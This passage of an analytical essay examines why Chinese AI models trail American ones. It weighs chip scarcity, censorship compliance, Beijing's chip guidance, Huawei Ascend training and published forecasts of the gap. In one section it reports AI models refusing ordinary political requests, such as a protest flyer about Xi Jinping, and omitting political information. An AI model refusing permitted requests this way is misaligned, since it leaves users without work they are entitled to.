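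Caution about products is harder to measure. Ito and Takaguchi report that shares in the Chinese company iFlytek fell by nearly 10% in October 2023 after its model described Mao as narrow-minded and intolerant. An executive who remembers this might cancel a feature or assign engineers to political testing. Cancelled features cannot explain CAISI's results, because CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without the developers' apps or outer filters. Lost engineering time could affect the weights, but there is no good measurement of how much is lost.

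ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) says that DeepSeek and others have built competitive models, even though observers had considered censorship almost certain to hinder them. Their success shows that compliance hasn't crippled Chinese models, but it could still have delayed them by a few weeks. A delay that short could easily go undetected because measurements of the lag are uncertain.

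A better experiment would train two copies of one base model, one with the political material and one without, using the same computing power for everything else. Researchers could then compare the copies on private tests of long tasks. To measure the effect of text left out of the pre-training data, they would also have to repeat pre-training, which would cost far more. Chinese developers could run the cheaper version, but they have little to gain from publishing the result.

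### Restrictions on American models

Content rules can widen the gap only if they weaken Chinese models more than American developers' own restrictions weaken American ones. American models refuse many requests on safety grounds. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI also measured the American models' skills with their outer safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a customer who wants help with hacking may get less from an American model than its score suggests.

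Models from outside China also omit political information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. It found refusals or selective omissions everywhere, mostly suited to the provider's home audience.

Chinese state media also influences American models through their training text. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a study in Nature that found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. When the researchers asked the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 84% of the time for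 GPT-4o and 88% of the time for Claude Opus.

The researchers also trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of scripted state news, after which it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. A fairly small amount of text can evidently change a model's political answers, which makes it more plausible that a developer could meet the Chinese rules without retraining the model's other skills.

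Some American models apply foreign speech restrictions to users outside the countries that impose them. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board ran tests from Australia on ten models, nine of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of governments in restrictive countries and 14% in freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Like political refusals in China, these refusals make a model less useful for certain tasks, but they are not evidence that it programs any worse.

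### Delays in release

Official review can delay a product without making the model less capable, though DeepSeek's quick succession of releases in 2026 suggests that established developers do not wait long. News reports give other causes for the delays of November 2026. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to American limits on computing power and distillation. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) adds that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may also slip to 2027 for these reasons. The reports do not mention content review, but it could still be a cause, because a Chinese company might find it safer to blame the American government than its own.

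In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models. Days later, a state-media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would not cover foreign users who reach a model through a website, app or API, but they could delay the publication of weights. A delay would make China's open-weight models look further behind than its best online services.

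Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases have continued even though the government puts equal emphasis on development and control.

Developers have begun to withhold more for security reasons, however. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, says that MiniMax and DeepSeek have delayed releasing weights. MiniMax also restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new M4 model and will offer them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. In internal tests, M4 had found serious software flaws and had broken cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks. If other developers do the same, tests of public Chinese models will understate what their developers can build, especially in hacking.

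## State priorities and the push for Chinese chips

The Chinese government could hold back language models even without restricting what they say. It could steer developers towards practical applications at the expense of general ability, or press them to use Chinese chips, which are scarce and harder to train on. The leading developers show little sign of having stopped trying to build frontier models. But the government has stopped them from importing many chips that the US was willing to let them buy.

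### What Beijing wants from AI

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, launched AI Plus, an initiative covering science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says the initiative made widespread adoption the central principle of Chinese AI policy. The State Council wants the uptake of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also calls for stronger basic models and more efficient training, so it is not asking developers to choose applications over capability.

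According to Chan, the current five-year plan also makes robots and other "embodied AI" a major priority and calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially in semiconductors. Embodied AI is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that speeds up many industries, not AGI.

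Chinese documents use the term 通用人工智能, which translators often render as AGI. Luong explains that it means AI with broad abilities and does not imply a system as intelligent as a person. An official who calls for it may only want one model useful in both hospitals and factories.

These priorities can cause a lag only if they take chips, money or staff away from general models, which could happen without anyone deciding to build a weaker model. Luong reports that Beijing subsidises users' access to models, which adds to demand. The extra requests take up chips that researchers could otherwise use, the problem Alibaba's Lin Junyang described.

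### Whether developers have given up on the frontier

Past training runs give some support to the state-priorities explanation. Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the Chinese model trained with the most computing power in 2025, at 1.5 × 10^25 operations. xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as many. American developers now have roughly ten times as many chips as Chinese developers. If that was also true then, Chinese developers were using a smaller share of their chips to train their biggest models. They may have been following Beijing's wishes, but a company that cannot serve all its customers might also limit training for commercial reasons.

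The models developers have built since then suggest the opposite. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes about twice as much computation per training token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A company that wanted only cheap tools for factories would have little reason to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Z.ai has been working on one of about the same size. This spending is better evidence of developers' aims than their talk of reaching AGI, which is easy and may please investors.

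The government has also paid for a lot of computing power. AI data centres have received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, according to a Reuters review of tenders reported in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Luong writes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. This support doesn't establish what the government wants, because a data centre can run a hospital's chatbot as well as train a frontier model.

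Beijing's rationing of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence of its priorities. When officials agreed in July 2026 to let in a limited number, they wanted companies to use them for training and to run finished models on Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. If Beijing cared only about applications, it would have had little reason to reserve its best imported chips for training new models.

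### What Beijing has told companies about Nvidia's chips

Beijing's campaign against Nvidia began with the H20. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned the company over concerns that H20s could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). Over the following weeks, officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Financial Times reported that companies also had to justify their H20 orders, a demand meant to promote chips from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon (summarized by OODA Loop).

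The guidance soon became stricter. In September the CAC told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. That autumn, officials ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Reuters' sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide. Most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, so the order could have affected a large share of them.

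In January 2026, a month after President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Chinese officials told customs agents that the chip was not permitted, without explaining why or for how long, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. They also told technology companies not to buy it unless absolutely necessary, such as for research with universities. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* quotes one person familiar with the instructions as calling them "basically a ban" and suggests that Beijing may have been seeking bargaining power.

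Demand for computing power then forced the government to retreat partially. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That was less than half of what Chinese companies had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026).

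By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The US government had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators said the companies could ship the chips to Hong Kong. Hong Kong was probably one of the few places acceptable to both governments, because it is outside the mainland's customs border but American export rules treat it as part of China, where the H200 licences require the chips to stay.

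About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries, but Beijing had still not approved large imports.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had just replaced Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive on an interim basis, said that the company was no longer sending licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American licences for the H200 still exist, but as of early December no new chips are entering China under them.

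### How much the guidance costs

Chinese companies had asked for more than 400,000 H200s. In processing speed, 400,000 H200s equal about 160,000 B300s, roughly a quarter of what the top five Chinese developers have between them in Pilz and Khan's estimate. The formula for the lag, L = ln R / ln g, gives a rough idea of what those chips would be worth. If Chinese developers had 1.25 times as much computing power and effective compute grew 13.5 times a year, the lag would shrink by

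12 × ln 1.25 / ln 13.5 ≈ 1 month.

This assumes that all the chips would go to the leading developers, and that those developers would otherwise have got none. The 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong would be worth about a month and a half. But a stockpile of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Servers with eight H200s had cost about 2 million yuan in China a year earlier, or very roughly $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips, and at half that price about 130,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile is much smaller than Reuters' sources believed.

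Blocking the H200 can have added little to the gap measured in autumn 2026, because Washington only began to consider licences in January and a developer needs months to install chips and train a model on them. Most of the harm should therefore appear in 2027. The 2025 guidance on the H20 came early enough to affect current models, but that chip is much better suited to serving users than to training.

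A lag with this cause would fit both scenarios. Developers would lack chips, as in the compute scenario, because of government guidance, as in the broader version of the compliance scenario. But they would not be choosing to build weaker models, since they asked for the chips and officials refused. Washington may also be partly responsible, since Chan argues that American controls pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency a priority.

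Beijing presumably accepts a chip shortage now in the hope of building a stronger chip industry. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites, while Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. But guaranteed customers help only if factories can make more chips. Caixin described a sellers' market in August 2026, in which a chipmaker that could secure production capacity was practically certain to find buyers, so rejecting Nvidia's H200s does not increase the supply of Huawei chips, at least in the short run.

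### Training on Huawei's chips

Developers who get Chinese chips may find them hard to train on. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, officials encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training, kept Ascend for inference and delayed the model. This account comes from a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

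The failed run was probably not the only cause of the delay. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) reports that labelling the training data also took longer than expected. Two months earlier, TechNode (2025) had relayed a different explanation from The Information, which blamed American limits on the H20 and said chief executive Liang Wenfeng was unhappy with R2's performance. These accounts are compatible, because a failed run on Ascend could have left DeepSeek with a weak model and in need of more Nvidia chips. But they all depend on anonymous sources, and none shows how many months the failed run added to the delay.

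Accounts of which chips trained DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, conflict. Fortune wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said only that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* cites an unnamed US official who said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

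Huawei and the official could both be right if DeepSeek pre-trained the model on Nvidia Blackwell chips and used Ascend for part of the post-training. DePue's analysis of the published weights found that V4-Flash's random starting values came from a Blackwell chip. V4's technical report does not settle the matter. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), an article on the Hangzhou municipal government's website, stresses that DeepSeek had verified its method for spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. But the method could work on Ascend even if DeepSeek never used those chips for a full training run.

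Stronger evidence came in July 2026 from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. Its paper *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. With publicly available software, the chips used only 11.67% of their rated speed for useful calculation. They spent more than half of the working time exchanging data with each other. The attention step was also inefficient, because it moves data in irregular patterns and leaves the chips' calculating units mostly idle. The team raised the useful share to 34.22% by changing how it divided the work between chips and rewriting the slowest pieces of software. DeepSeek got about the same share from Nvidia's H800s when it trained V3.

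The group, which included Huawei, used at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. At 34% of their rated speed, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs would need about 14 months to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training. Ten thousand would need six weeks if they worked equally well together, which is a big assumption because larger clusters exchange more data and have more faults. The group's own task was much smaller. They taught the model to solve planning problems such as scheduling and transport, raising its average score on them from 70% to 77%.

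Ascend chips have therefore become usable for training since 2025, at least for specialists with Huawei's help. There is still no good public evidence that anyone has pre-trained a leading Chinese model on them from start to finish. Until someone does, a developer that follows Beijing's advice risks losing months to technical trouble as well as having fewer chips.

### Money as a separate limit

Chinese developers would probably still have less computing power even if both governments let them buy any chip, because they have less money. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's major cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate for China was $98 billion. The $40 billion figure seems to leave out ByteDance, which later considered spending $70 billion in 2026. The four American companies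 plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, so the gap is large on any of these figures.

Private investment in AI is even more heavily concentrated in the United States. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put the 2024 total at $109 billion there and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese state money and what large companies spend from their own profits, so they measure funding for start-ups better than spending by Alibaba or ByteDance.

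Chinese developers also earn less for similar work. In early 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index, but Moonshot charged $1.20 per million tokens while OpenAI charged $4.81. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese consumers' reluctance to pay for software. Open weights can reduce revenue further, because other companies can run the model without paying the developer for each answer. Chan thinks American companies are far more successful at earning money directly from their models.

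The largest Chinese companies can nevertheless afford far more hardware than they are getting. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American controls, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Companies willing to spend that much on weaker chips could pay for better ones if they were allowed to buy them.

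Start-ups are in a different position because they have less money to spend on chips. MiniMax raised $619 million in its Hong Kong listing. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the mainland. Spending all of the $619 million on such servers would buy about 5,500 H200s, equivalent to about 2,200 B300s. The top five Chinese developers have the equivalent of 130,000 B300s each on average. Start-ups can rent chips instead, but they need money for that too.

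Chip restrictions make this lack of money worse. The same server cost about a third as much a year earlier, before unofficial buyers bid up the price of the limited supply. At the old price, MiniMax could have bought the equivalent of about 6,600 B300s, three times as many but still only 5% of the average for the top five. Looser rules would therefore help a start-up buy more with its budget, but could not by themselves give it the resources of a large company.

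Money does not determine which Chinese company has the best model, however. Moonshot is a start-up, yet its Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were among the strongest Chinese models of 2026. ByteDance has one of the largest budgets in the country but was months late with Doubao 2.2. Moonshot may have succeeded partly through distillation and renting chips abroad, both of which became harder in the autumn. If they stay hard, start-ups will have to rely more on buying scarce chips at high prices, and ByteDance's larger budget should begin to matter more.

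## What each scenario predicts for the gap

If scarce chips cause the lag, it should change when the ratio of American to Chinese computing power changes, but if content rules cause it, it should stay much the same until Beijing changes those rules. The restrictions of autumn 2026 made chips harder to get but did not change the content rules, so models released over the next two years should provide a better test of the two explanations than any earlier models.

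### If scarce chips are the cause

The formula that converts a shortage of computing power into a lag also applies to Rhodium Group's projected ratios. In autumn 2026 Chinese models were about five months behind, and Rhodium Group put the ratio at about 6 to 1. If effective compute grows 13.5 times a year, doubling the ratio adds 3.2 months to the lag and halving it subtracts the same amount. The table assumes that Chinese developers keep whatever they now gain from efficiency and distillation.

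| US policy | Lag in 2027 | Lag in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Lag in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Tighter | 8 months | 10 months | 4 months |

Faster progress in algorithms would make the lag less sensitive to chips. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and physical compute fivefold, doubling the compute ratio adds only about two months to the lag. The ratio would also take time to affect models, so a ratio of 12 to 1 in 2027 would mainly affect the models of 2028.

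The US government wants a wider gap. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government wrote the November rule to "undermine the ability" of companies from China and other "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

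The November rule alone may have a modest effect. If Chinese developers rent a quarter of their computing power abroad and lose all of that quarter, the ratio would rise by a third, which would add about 1.3 months to the lag.

The gap would narrow if American data-centre construction slowed. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, called the American lead in data centres fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, according to Freedom Frequency. Electricity can't replace missing chips, but it would let Chinese companies install new ones quickly if chip supply improved.

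### If government rules are the cause

A gap caused by content rules should be similar across Chinese companies, since ByteDance and a small start-up have to pass the same tests.

The rules exempt models that a company uses only for research or among its own staff. If compliance causes the gap, those models should be better than the public ones at tasks unrelated to politics. But American companies also have stronger models in-house, so finding one at a Chinese company would not be enough to support the compliance scenario.

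If compliance causes the lag, the lag should also change after the rules do. In November 2025 the new national standard dropped the ban on training with information that China blocks. If that ban had been holding models back, models pre-trained afterwards should have gained on American ones. Moonshot probably pre-trained Kimi K3 after the change, but K3's lag on the ECI when it launched in July 2026 was about five months, roughly the same as Kimi K2.6's at its launch in April. This is a weak test, because developers may have ignored the ban while it applied or kept filtering after it ended. China's planned AI law could provide a better test if it changes what developers have to do to the model itself.

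If state priorities are the cause, the lag should respond to other decisions in Beijing, above all how many Nvidia chips it lets in.

### If both contribute

In the mixed case, removing one cause shortens the lag only by that cause's share. The last two rows of the table use an assumed split of the five-month lag, with four months due to chips and one to content rules.

| Scenario | Condition | Expected lag | Abilities most affected |
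|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Tighter US controls, slow growth in Chinese chip output | 8 months in 2027, 10 in 2030 | Long programming and agentic tasks, factual knowledge |
| Compute | Looser US controls, fast growth in Chinese chip output | 6 months in 2027, 2 in 2030 | The same, but less severely |
| Compliance | As many chips as American developers, same content rules | Still about 5 months | Political subjects most, other subjects to some extent |
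| Compliance | Few chips, no content rules | Close to zero after a model generation or two | None in particular |
| Mixed | As many chips as American developers, same content rules | About 1 month | Political subjects, agents that research current affairs |
| Mixed | Few chips, no content rules | About 4 months | Long programming and agentic tasks, factual knowledge |

The two causes may also make each other worse. Correcting a model until it passes official tests takes staff and some computing power, which leaves a developer short of both with even less for other work.

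### Published forecasts

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the US government tightens controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and disrupts distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, the government does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China. It argues that this advantage would grow because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

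At the growth rates used above, an 11-to-1 compute advantage gives a lead of about 11 months, so the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible if Chinese developers lose nearly all their current gains from efficiency and distillation. A 24-month lead would require about 180 times as much effective compute, so American algorithms would also have to be about 17 times as efficient as Chinese ones, which is a lot to expect by 2028. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

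The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much shorter lag. Its *Why America Wins* explains why China stays three to six months behind through 2028 in the group's scenario. The scenario assumes that the United States keeps about 75% of the world's advanced chips and China 15%. But starting in 2026, China gathers most of its share into one national project, while American companies stay separate. The Chinese project then has 10% of the world's chips, and the leading American company has 15% to 20%.

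Pilz and Khan's more recent estimates give a similar result. The top five Chinese developers together have the equivalent of about 650,000 B300 chips, while an average top-five American developer has 1.37 million. Combining the Chinese chips would cut the average American developer's advantage from about tenfold to about twofold, and the formula's predicted lag from 11 months to about three and a half. The gain would be smaller in practice because the chips are of different kinds, are spread across different sites and are often used to serve customers.

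There is no public sign of such a project, and the leading Chinese companies still train rival models. The forecast lag has been about right so far, even though one of its main assumptions has not come true. The AI Futures Project also thinks slower AI progress would favour China, which could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly. The group says it is most concerned about AI systems with the wrong goals and would prefer an international agreement to a race.

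scaling01 made no assumptions about policy and simply extended past trends. On the ECI, the Chinese trend never crosses the American one and reaches the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. The two projections use the same method, so the disagreement comes from the choice of index. Both also assume that Chinese developers keep the access to chips and American models that they had in July. scaling01 writes under a pseudonym, so readers can't easily check for a commercial interest.

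Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, concluded from Kimi K3 that China had already caught up, writing that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old. Fedasiuk's claim is fair for that index but not for broader measures such as the ECI. Think tanks don't sell models, but they do get attention for striking conclusions.

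Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, said that distillation could not explain K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. If he is right, blocking distillation may widen the gap less than Anthropic expects.

By November most new forecasts pointed to a wider gap. Ahmed reported that the lag could reach nine months, and Dan Wang estimated that it was already six to nine months. Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run because of its electricity, researchers and efforts to use AI throughout the economy. In Freedom Frequency, a Hoover Institution publication, he now gives more weight to the growing gap in chips and expects China to need at least another decade to make competitive ones.

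Wang also describes a political risk that neither scenario covers well. The heads of Chinese AI companies know that the state could turn on them as it did on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. That might make them more cautious about expanding even if no content rule affected their models.

### How past forecasts have done

The LessWrong essay's central prediction, that Chinese models would continue to trail, has held for more than three years. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* made a bolder prediction, that a Chinese developer would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard. The result was due in October 2026, and the prediction seems to have failed. Chinese models reached the top five, but none is known to have taken and held first place. K3 came first in a test of front-end coding, but the prediction excluded such narrow wins.

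Forecasters erred in both directions in July. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs...*, SemiAnalysis called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" about a week before Moonshot released K3. The day after the release, Axios declared the American lead "gone" in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Both claims were too strong, since K3 was third on one popular index and about five months behind on the ECI. The newsletter Interconnects came closer, estimating a gap of three to five months.

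According to Fortune, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. Moonshot's K3 scored more than four points below Fable 5 on the ECI, a gap that would take about four months to close at Moonshot's past pace. So although K3 seemed to prove the analysts wrong, they may have been off by only a month or two.

Claims that China had caught up looked much weaker by December. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index.

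Artificial Analysis had added harder reasoning problems, real software engineering tasks and more private tests to its index in late October. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new version shows differences that older benchmarks did not. The new tests probably explain part of the drop, and newer American models explain some of the rest. The change in tests also makes scaling01's projection for late 2027 hard to check, because the index it used no longer exists in the same form.

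### Why a lag of the same length could matter more

The gap in ability between two models depends on how long the lag is and how fast models are improving. If progress becomes twice as fast, a five-month lag leaves a model as far behind as a ten-month lag did before. scaling01 measures ability by the length of programming task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a person. That length doubles about every four months, so a model with a five-month lead can complete tasks 2.4 times as long. If it doubled every two months, the same lead would mean tasks 5.7 times as long.

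Progress at Anthropic already seems to have sped up. The evaluation group METR studied the company from August to October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that estimate, and a smaller speedup, 1.4 times, for all developers together. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

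Comparisons of public models may miss some of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that newer data that included unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains what this implies about research. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. To double overall progress without faster growth in compute, developers have to improve their algorithms two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

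speed of algorithmic progress = k × √(labour × experiment compute),

where k is a constant. If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

The same formula suggests that a shortage of chips will slow developers more as AI takes over research. A developer with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute and equal labour would find improvements at 32% of the leader's speed. But AI researchers also run on chips, so a developer with a tenth of the chips might also have only a tenth of the AI labour, and would then find improvements at a tenth of the leader's speed. Copying published methods would make up some of the difference.

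Content rules do not compound in this way, because they exempt models that a company uses only for its own research. A lag that kept growing because of AI-assisted research would therefore fit the compute scenario better.

祁 expects that a stable lag could turn into a difference in research speed, but sees too little evidence to say that it has. Suppose the gap is now ten ECI points, and American models gain 24 points a year while Chinese models gain 12. The Chinese models are five months behind on the backward-looking measure. A year later the gap is 22 points, and they are 11 months behind on the same measure. At their own pace, they would need another 22 months to reach the level American models have at that point.

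These rates are close to those scaling01 found for Anthropic (25 points a year) and Moonshot (13.8). But Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 without Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's was only 14.3. The case for a growing gap therefore relied heavily on one developer and, to some extent, on one model.

Faster research could also shorten the lag. If both sides' effective compute grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same ratio of chips would produce a lag of half as many months. The Chinese model K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, which can reduce the compute that experiments need. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers use American models in their research, so they may share in some of the acceleration.

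### Why it could matter less

Many customers don't need the best model. Once a model can reliably sort invoices or translate an ordinary contract, a stronger one adds little, so a five-month lag only delays an adequate Chinese model by five months.

Price may then decide which model a company uses. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task and Fable 5 cost $2.75, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. But K3 was only about 10% cheaper than the nearest strong American alternative, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.06. 祁 says some newer OpenAI and Google models do well on both ability and cost. Chinese developers can't rely on low prices alone, although customers who want to run a model on their own computers will still value open weights.

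In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, cheap and "good enough" Chinese models gain a growing share of the world market, and China's faster adoption makes up for slightly weaker models. That outcome would be compatible with either explanation of the lag, scarce computing power or compliance with government rules.

A lag of a few months matters much more when rivals compete directly. A model that finds software flaws before anyone else gives its owner time to exploit or repair them. A five-month lag can therefore be a serious problem for a government's cyber defences even if it is unimportant to an accounting firm.

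### Observations that would favour one scenario

One new model won't settle the question. scaling01's 90% interval for K3's ECI score was more than four points wide, or about four months of progress at the frontier's earlier pace, while losing all rented chips might add only a month or two to the lag. Forecasters will need results from several developers on the same broad scale, including private tests.

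| Date | Observation | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| After 17 February 2027 | Whether US officials license foreign data centres that already have large Chinese customers | If they license most of them, the compute scenario predicts little widening from the November rule |
| By 18 June 2027 | Whether a Chinese model has reached Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161 | If none has, Chinese progress has fallen below the 90% range of the July trend |
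| Late 2027 | The lag of the first major models pre-trained mainly after November 2026 | A wider lag, especially on long private tasks, would favour the compute scenario |
| Late 2028 | The lag two model generations after the November restrictions | Eight months or more with unchanged content rules would favour the compute scenario |
| About a year after any large import of Nvidia chips | Whether the lag has shrunk | No change after a large improvement in the chip ratio would count against the compute scenario |
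| One model generation after any major change in content rules | Whether the lag in programming and mathematics has changed | A clear change with a steady chip ratio would favour the compliance scenario |

The second generation may not be released before 2028, because Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases if it loses its overseas computing power. The first generation is a poorer test, since developers may have trained some of its models on chips they rented before the rule.

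If the lag is still about five months in late 2028 even though the chip ratio has doubled, that would be evidence against the compute scenario. It would not be enough to support the compliance scenario, because better methods could also explain it. The compliance scenario would have better support if a Chinese developer with plenty of chips still trailed on tasks unrelated to politics, then improved after the rules changed.

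If Chinese models fall further behind, Google and Meta can serve as a comparison, because they have plenty of chips and no Chinese content rules to follow. If they also lose ground to Anthropic and OpenAI, the leaders' advantage in AI-assisted research would be a likelier cause than export controls. If Google and Meta keep up while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all fall back at the same time, the restrictions on chips and distillation would be the more likely cause.
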